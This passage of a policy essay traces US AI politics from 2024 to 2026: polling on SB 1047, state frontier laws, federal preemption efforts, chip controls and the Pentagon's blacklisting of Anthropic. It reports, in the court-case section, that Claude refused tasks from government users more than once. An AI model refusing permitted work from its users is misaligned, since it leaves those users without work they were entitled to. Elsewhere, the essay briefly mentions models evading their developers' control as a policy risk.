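| AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation | 59% in July, 65% in early August, 70% in late August | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophes that precautions might have prevented |
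| Economic Security Project, linked to a sponsor of the bill | 78% | Tests and safeguards against biological weapons and power cuts |
| Center for AI Safety, linked to a sponsor of the bill | 77% | Almost the same wording |
| California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | 28%, with 46% opposed | A new state agency, fines for small startups, and jobs leaving California |

The Economic Security Project polled registered voters nationwide, while the AI Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety polled Californians. The wording of the questions matters far more than who was polled. The Chamber of Commerce told respondents that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". One critic rightly called its question "badly biased". The penalties for developers applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune,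 which few small startups could afford.

The friendlier questions were more accurate but one-sided. They described a danger and a sensible-sounding remedy, but left out what the remedy might cost and why anyone objected to it. In effect, the supporters polled people on p and r, while the Chamber polled them on C and q × A. The 42-percentage-point gap between the Chamber's result and the AI Policy Institute's last one suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion of the bill. The title of Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) therefore claims too much. People probably liked the idea of safety testing, but that doesn't show they would have supported SB 1047 after hearing both sides.

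### The votes and the veto

All four legislators named on the bill were Democrats. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records that the Senate first passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting. After the summer's publicity, the bill was weaker but more divisive. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, with two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, joining 46 of the chamber's 62 Democrats in voting yes. The other 16 Democrats voted no or did not vote. The noes included Kevin McCarty and Cottie Petrie-Norris, whom the legislative tracker Plural lists as Democrats. The next day the Senate, which then had 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, approved the amended bill by 30 to 9, close to the result of a strict party-line vote.

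Newsom acknowledged the danger even as he vetoed the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Newsom objected to regulating models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also impose strict standards on large models doing basic tasks, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings or for important decisions. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that Newsom was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are consistent, because if size is a bad measure of danger, a rule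 based on it will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones.

Newsom seemed to prefer a rule based on where people use AI. Such a rule would catch a faulty system in a hospital or a power station, but it could miss a general-purpose chatbot that helps somebody make a biological weapon, because the chatbot's ordinary setting doesn't look risky. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law by Wiener that again singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. He evidently accepted a size threshold when the duties attached to it were lighter, which suggests that the cost of compliance mattered more to him than the veto message implied.

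Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. In CalChamber's official response, the Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor but also described efforts to promote AI safety as "critical". Newsom asked a group of experts to help design better rules, including Li, who had campaigned against the bill. The legislature did not override the veto. An override would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

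A Democrat wrote SB 1047, Democrats cast nearly all the votes for it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Nine Democratic members of Congress also opposed it. Being a Democrat therefore did not reliably predict a Californian politician's view of the bill. Opponents of the bill did not necessarily think AI was safe, either. This one bill provides much less evidence about Republicans, because Democrats dominate California and Republican votes could not have changed the outcome in either chamber.

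## 2025 to mid-2026: deregulation in Washington and the Republican split

From January 2025, Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. That month Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending the federal reporting rules for frontier AI. Republicans then disagreed about what should replace them. The White House and its allies in the technology industry wanted very few rules, and none from the states. Other Republicans, many of them governors and state legislators, wanted to regulate AI themselves, mostly for reasons unrelated to human extinction.

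### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance explained the new administration's approach at an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he listed four aims: to keep American AI the world's standard, to avoid regulation that would kill the industry "just as it's taking off", to keep AI free of ideological bias, and to have it create jobs. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes that he also said safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

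Vance did not estimate the danger. He argued that regulation would make society give up benefits and might benefit the companies asking for it. In a recording on Dailymotion, he says that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would serve the people or the incumbent. Marc Andreessen had made the same argument in 2023. Vance had also worked in venture capital, for Peter Thiel, the early donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute.

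In the speech, Vance promised that the government would make sure the most powerful AI systems were built in the United States with American chips. This is industrial policy, so the speech was not a case for a small state.

### The moratorium on state laws

With no federal rules restricting it, the industry worried most about state laws. Reason, a libertarian magazine, counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force by the summer of 2025 and nearly 1,000 more on the way. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

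Republicans used the budget bill because a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass one by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, and a plain ban on state AI laws would probably have broken it. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes how Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, instead made the ban a condition of federal broadband funding. States could keep their AI laws but would lose the funding if they enforced them.

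There was disagreement over how much money states would lose. According to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House* (2025), the final version applied to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new money. An even split among the 50 states would give each $10 million, a small sum for giving up a decade of lawmaking. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that earlier wording put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk.

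Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain laws, then backed out. She said in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

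The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. After Blackburn withdrew her support, it was going to fail, and no senator gained anything by voting to keep it. The opposition before the vote is better evidence of a Republican split. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

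Blackburn was open to preemption but wanted Congress to pass protections for children and privacy first, and in March 2026 she published her own draft of a national AI law. Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. A senator could therefore vote against the moratorium even if they thought there was no chance of an AI catastrophe.

Three weeks after the vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Most of its more than 90 recommendations were meant to speed up AI development, for instance through faster permits for data centers and support for open models. It also proposed keeping federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving them free to pass "prudent laws". But the plan also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for government tests of whether frontier models could help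 with cyberattacks or weapons. Politico's *Poll* names Dean Ball, the self-described opponent of almost all AI regulation, as its lead author. The plan shows that an administration can prepare for serious dangers from AI without wanting power to forbid anything.

### What the two sides argued

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, was the leading advocate of deregulation. He and allied investors such as Andreessen argued that rules would slow American companies and help China, that 50 sets of state laws would ruin startups, and that big companies wanted regulation to protect themselves.

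Under the decision rule, the China argument makes r negative. The complaint about differing state laws is about cost, and it supports a single strict federal law just as much as it supports no law. Sacks also disputed the danger. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X in August 2025, because no company's AI had improved itself so fast that it left the others behind. That is evidence against a sudden takeoff by a single project, but people could also lose control of AI systems that several companies had developed at about the same pace.

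The Republicans on the other side had less in common. Senator Josh Hawley argued on federalist grounds that states should be able to try different rules, and warned that AI threatened working people's jobs. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, used his *War Room* podcast to campaign against the moratorium and the influence of technology billionaires. Blackburn and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, talked mostly about protecting children.

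Religion also played a part. Tom Leek, the Republican sponsor of DeSantis's bill, saw "an inherent evilness" in letting machines form relationships that users believe are real. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez asked Trump to support useful AI but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Their letter combined a religious argument with a fear that AI safety advocates share.

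### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks directed the capture argument at one company, Anthropic. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and admitted he was deeply afraid. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

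Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a public statement a week later. He wrote that the company had praised much of the Action Plan and preferred a national standard, but had opposed the ten-year moratorium and backed California's SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. He added that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, which were among its most important customers.

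The revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was using SB 53 to crush small competitors, since the law's strictest duties applied to Anthropic and not to them. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that Anthropic wanted an advantage over rivals of its own size, because a developer that already publishes its safety plans spends little to comply with a law requiring them, while a more careless one spends more. Whether this is regulatory capture or the law's intended effect depends on whether the plans make anyone safer.

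Sacks's claim about the "frenzy" was harder to defend. Anthropic could have influenced the few bills on frontier models, but many of the nearly 1,000 proposals concerned issues such as deepfakes and discrimination, which legislators had their own reasons to address.

### Which Republicans fear extinction

On 22 October 2025, the day after Amodei's reply, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably. Unlike the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, the ban had no end date.

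Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The Democrat Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

The statement's preamble mentions human extinction after listing economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control. Bannon and Beck therefore signed a document that treats extinction as a real possibility, but, as with the pause letter, either could have signed mainly for other reasons, such as jobs or human dignity.

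Hawley went further than most Republicans. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The bill refers to loss of control and calls for information on whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity". It gives no probability, but the clause suggests that its sponsors do not dismiss the idea.

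DeSantis warned of "an age of darkness and deceit", a fear about morals and truth, and Blackburn complained about the exploitation of children and musicians. Neither statement is about extinction. Sacks and Vance disagreed with all four of these Republicans over state laws, but mostly with Hawley and Bannon over existential risk.

### The December 2025 order

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, through the annual defense bill, and failed again. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that they were looking at other options (Neenan 2025, *Scalise*). Nine days later Trump signed an executive order.

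A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The text in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead directs federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force that does nothing but challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
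- States on that list would lose broadband money left over after the networks themselves had been paid for, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, were to look for ways in which federal rules might override state ones.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress.

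The order justifies this by citing the race against "adversaries", the burden of 50 different regimes on startups, and ideology. It singles out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it claims may force AI models to produce false results. The order does not give catastrophic risk as a reason for or against state laws.

An exemption for state child safety laws caused confusion. The draft law for Congress was not supposed to override those laws, but the exemption applied only to the draft. The order did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or officials from lobbying against one.

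Federal agencies were slow to carry out the order. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported that the Commerce Department had still not released its list after the March deadline. This delayed other parts of the order, because the Federal Communications Commission's deadline ran from the list's publication and the funding penalty depended on it. Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'* (2026) reported that states were still waiting in late June for guidance on the leftover broadband money.

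Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but allowed discrimination meant to promote diversity. The dispute is about race, sex and state power, so the two sides could agree entirely about existential risk.

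Private pressure worked faster than the order's official procedures. *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (Louisiana Illuminator, 2026) found that state legislators dropped at least a third of their nearly 20 AI bills after Trump's threats over funding, though some legislators could not tell which bills would offend him. The White House lobbied in at least six Republican-controlled states, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by PYMNTS.

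### Utah and Florida

Utah's House Bill 286 came closest to what AI safety advocates wanted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed requiring developers of frontier models to publish plans for protecting the public and children, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. A House committee approved the bill unanimously. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a conservative defense of the bill, stressed that it created no new agency and gave private lawyers no new right to sue. Those features limit the harm officials and courts could do with the bill, which is usually what small-government conservatives care about most when judging regulation.

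On 12 February 2026 the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), stating that the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gives no reasons and suggests no amendments. The bill's Senate sponsor, the Republican Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026) asked.

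Utah's Republicans disagreed about which parts of AI a state should regulate. Governor Spencer Cox had argued that protecting children from AI was the states' job. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Schultz sympathized with the White House about national security. Party leaders did not want the state to regulate how companies develop AI. Fiefia answered that he was not telling anyone how to build a model, only asking "how you're going to keep our kids safe".

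In the floor debate he relied mostly on the case of a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. The Republican majority leader then had the bill set aside, and it never got a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026). A separate bill on companion chatbots, which imitate friends or romantic partners, continued to advance. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March to protest the pressure on Utah.

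DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" in Florida had less to do with catastrophic risk. It would have required parents' consent before companion chatbots could talk to minors, made the bots remind users that they are not human, and let parents opt their children out of AI tools at school. Companies would have had 45 days to correct violations before facing fines of up to $50,000. The state Senate passed it in March with only two votes against, both from Republicans (Caputo, 2026, *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*). The House speaker, Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to bring it to the floor and said that his chamber and the White House were "on the same page" in wanting Washington to handle AI.

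DeSantis tried again in a special session in April. The Senate voted 37 to 1 in favor, but Perez refused again, this time because nobody had filed the bill before the session began. The administration had contacted Perez about the bill, but it is hard to know how much that mattered, because he and DeSantis were already feuding and he also refused a "medical freedom" bill that had nothing to do with AI. White House influence is clearer in Utah, where the bill had unanimous support in committee until the memo arrived.

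### The state laws that passed

Three large states with Democratic governors and legislatures passed frontier AI laws much like Utah's failed bill. Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, protects whistleblowers, and makes companies report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. These risks include models that help with biological weapons or evade their developers' control. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

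New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar publication duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026).

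Most Republicans in New York's Senate voted for the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans must have voted yes. The bill they supported was stricter than the final law because it also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the act in December, days after Trump's order.

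Most New York Republican senators thus supported a tougher law than the Utah bill that a Republican White House called unfixable. Unlike federal officials, state legislators do not conduct foreign policy towards China, and they lose authority under preemption. New York Republicans also had less to fear from the president's displeasure than Utah Republicans, who had the majority to pass their bill. These explanations are guesses, but party membership alone cannot account for the difference. Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that by June 2026 lawmakers of both parties were regulating AI despite the warning.

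### Washington tries again

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the recommendations that Trump had promised in his order. In the four-page document, it asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens". The recommendations were not binding, and Congress did not act on them that spring.

As concern about cyberattacks grew, the administration moved cautiously towards overseeing frontier models. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives. The version he signed on 2 June invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. It shortened the review from 90 days to 30, as Taft's *President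 Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. The order gives the government no power to block models and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

Two days later, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its terms. Developers with over $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks that cover how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as California, 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them.

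Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the effort, and Lori Trahan, his Democratic partner from Massachusetts, offered many of the protections safety advocates had won in the states, but advocates still objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the bill would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to loss of control but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states.

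Democrats in Congress were also divided, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Some preferred to compromise with Republicans, while others wanted much broader regulation. Many expected to have more power after the November elections and saw little reason to settle for a weak law in June.

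## 2022 to 2026: industrial policy and government control of AI companies

The Trump administration opposed safety rules for AI, and the White House called Utah's transparency bill unfixable, but the administration intervened in the industry in other ways. By the summer of 2026, it was deciding who could buy American AI chips, had acquired about a tenth of Intel for the government, and had tried to make an AI company drop conditions from a military contract. Some of its critics wanted the government to go much further and own half of the largest AI companies.

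### Chip subsidies and the Intel stake

The CHIPS and Science Act, which Joe Biden signed in August 2022, provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion to help companies build and expand factories. Taiwan made most of the world's advanced chips, and supporters feared that a Chinese attack there would cut off the supply. Seventeen Senate Republicans voted for the act. Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, who later took opposite sides on state AI laws, voted against it. Bernie Sanders also voted against it, objecting to giving public money to profitable companies without the government getting a share in return.

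Trump called the act "a horrible, horrible thing" in March 2025. Five months later, his administration used $8.9 billion already promised to Intel to buy shares in the company. This gave the government the 10% stake that Fortune (2026) mentions, but no seat on Intel's board. Sanders approved, since the deal was close to what he had asked for in 2022. Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican senator from Kentucky, asked whether it was "a step toward socialism". They disagreed about government ownership, and their disagreement did not depend on how dangerous either man thought AI was.

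### Controls on chips for China

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials said they wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programs and surveillance. The controls also appealed to many AI safety advocates because only a few companies can make the chips that frontier AI needs, so a government that tracks and withholds those chips has some control over who can build frontier systems. A longer American lead could also give developers more time for safety work. Critics replied that the controls would push China to build its own chips and make an international agreement harder to reach. In the decision rule, this is a disagreement about r, the share of the risk that the controls remove.

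Anthropic has publicly supported strict export controls, while Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has opposed them. David Sacks wanted to export widely so that other countries would depend on American technology. The Trump administration restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip for a 25% share. This loosened a restriction, but charging a company for permission to trade still uses a great deal of state power.

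Chinese developers could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access", November 2026).

Trump's June order on frontier models had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, so at the end of 2026 an American company could release even the world's most powerful model without a federal license. A data center abroad might still need a federal license to rent out the chips used to train that model.

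### Land and electricity for data centers

Presidents of both parties used federal property to speed up AI development. In January 2025 Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments to offer sites for very large data centers. In July Trump replaced that order with one that also sped up permits, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The department also used emergency powers to keep aging coal plants running, partly on the grounds that data centers were increasing electricity demand.

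Government support for AI development can reverse the usual positions. Someone with a high p(doom) has reason to want the government to do less, because its support brings dangerous AI closer. An accelerationist who objects to every safety agency may welcome that support. A consistent libertarian might oppose both safety agencies and subsidies.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its limits on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts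 in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully hold records on millions of people but have too few staff to read them. AI would remove that limit without any change in the law.

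The Pentagon thought such decisions belonged to the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that his concerns were understandable, but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended this position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that a company can criticize the government and turn down its business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

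Few people would want weapons manufacturers to decide how a democracy fights, so Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department switch, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so. The lawsuits were about what the government did to Anthropic beyond switching suppliers.

### The ban

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Republicans had accused Biden of overreach for using the same act to collect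 reports on safety tests, a far smaller demand than forcing a company to supply a product on the government's terms.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. In March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

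Trump and Hegseth both described the contract dispute in partisan terms. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. But talks continued, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

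### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had given different courts authority over the two laws.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Defense procurement law from 2010 | Supply chain security law from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
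| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. In a four-page written justification, the government claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access or shut down a model once the military was running it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are equally hard to inspect. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

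The appeals court saw the risk differently. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the point about access by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports from the opinion that Claude had also refused tasks from government users more than once. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved an ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the one made for national security work, and Lin found no sign that the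 agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and rejected the claim that the exclusion was retaliation for the company's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deceptive sabotage and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own conditions. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

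Her warning is hard to dismiss, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation whatever the motive, the government could in principle apply the label to almost any of them. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings in favor of presidents.

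The case was still open in November. The label under the 2018 law remains in force and bars Claude from Pentagon systems, including those that contractors run for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling allows other agencies to use Anthropic's models and contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

### Who took Anthropic's side

Anthropic drew support from an unusual alliance. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for the company from the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians and technology trade groups. The American Federation of Teachers joined one brief, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, also signed a brief for Anthropic. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government.

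Ball's position was consistent with his classical liberalism, which favors limits on state power whichever party holds it. Anthropic and the administration, however, reversed their usual roles. Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of using regulation to capture the state, was asking judges to restrain the government. The administration, which had warned against government stifling innovation, was claiming the right to cut a leading AI company off from much of its market.

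These briefs show that opposition to state power can unite people who disagree about safety legislation. They aren't evidence of how voters or most politicians reacted, and many of the signers probably cared about free speech or contract law and had no strong view about AI.

The dispute is also evidence about q, the chance that officials abuse their powers. Anyone persuaded by Lin or Henderson should raise their estimate. But neither of the laws Hegseth used was about AI safety, so defeating every AI safety bill would not have protected Anthropic. A licensing agency like the one Sam Altman proposed in 2023 would have let officials also threaten to revoke the company's license. A law that only required Anthropic to publish its safety plans would have given them much less to threaten it with. Someone alarmed by the dispute therefore has a stronger reason to oppose licensing than to oppose transparency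 rules.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted much closer ties between the government and AI companies in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected AI to match human researchers by around 2027, automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence. He thought officials would not leave this to startups once they understood what was coming. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some kind of AI project, which he compared to the Manhattan Project.

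He thought the project might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors. AI companies and cloud providers would contribute people and computers under government direction, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He did not expect the government simply to seize the companies.

Aschenbrenner's forecast was partly a recommendation. He worried that Chinese spies would steal the weights of the most capable models, and believed that only a government could stop them. He also thought that a period of dangerous and very rapid AI progress would need a clear chain of command, and that a secure American lead could allow time to make superintelligence safe. He wrote much more about these safety and security reasons than about how to share the profits.

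He rejected both the pessimists who wanted to stop AI and the accelerationists who dismissed its dangers, and he wanted the United States to win the race to superintelligence. A safety advocate could accept his estimate of the danger and still oppose the project because it might intensify that race. By late 2026 the government had not taken charge of frontier AI development, though the Pentagon dispute showed that it would go to great lengths to get a model on its own terms.

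### Sanders's plan for public ownership

Bernie Sanders wanted public control mostly for different reasons. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), a public fund would end up owning half of each leading company. A seven-member board, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, would control the fund's votes. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI operations, so that the tax applied only to the AI operations.

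The fund would hold about $7 trillion in shares, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). It could spend 5% of its value each year, or about $350 billion, and Sanders estimated that Americans would initially receive around $1,000 each. Paying that to roughly 340 million people would cost $340 billion, leaving very little for the health care, education and housing he also wanted to fund. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. If private shareholders received dividends at the same rate, the companies would have to pay out a total of $700 billion a year, but Sanders acknowledged that many of them are not yet profitable.

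Sanders gave both safety and distributive reasons. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he called it a "very real fear" that AI smarter than humans could eventually act independently, with potentially catastrophic results. He then discussed who would own AI and who would benefit from it. His press release mentioned jobs, privacy and mental health. A summary of the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists public safety among the board's goals, alongside workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency.

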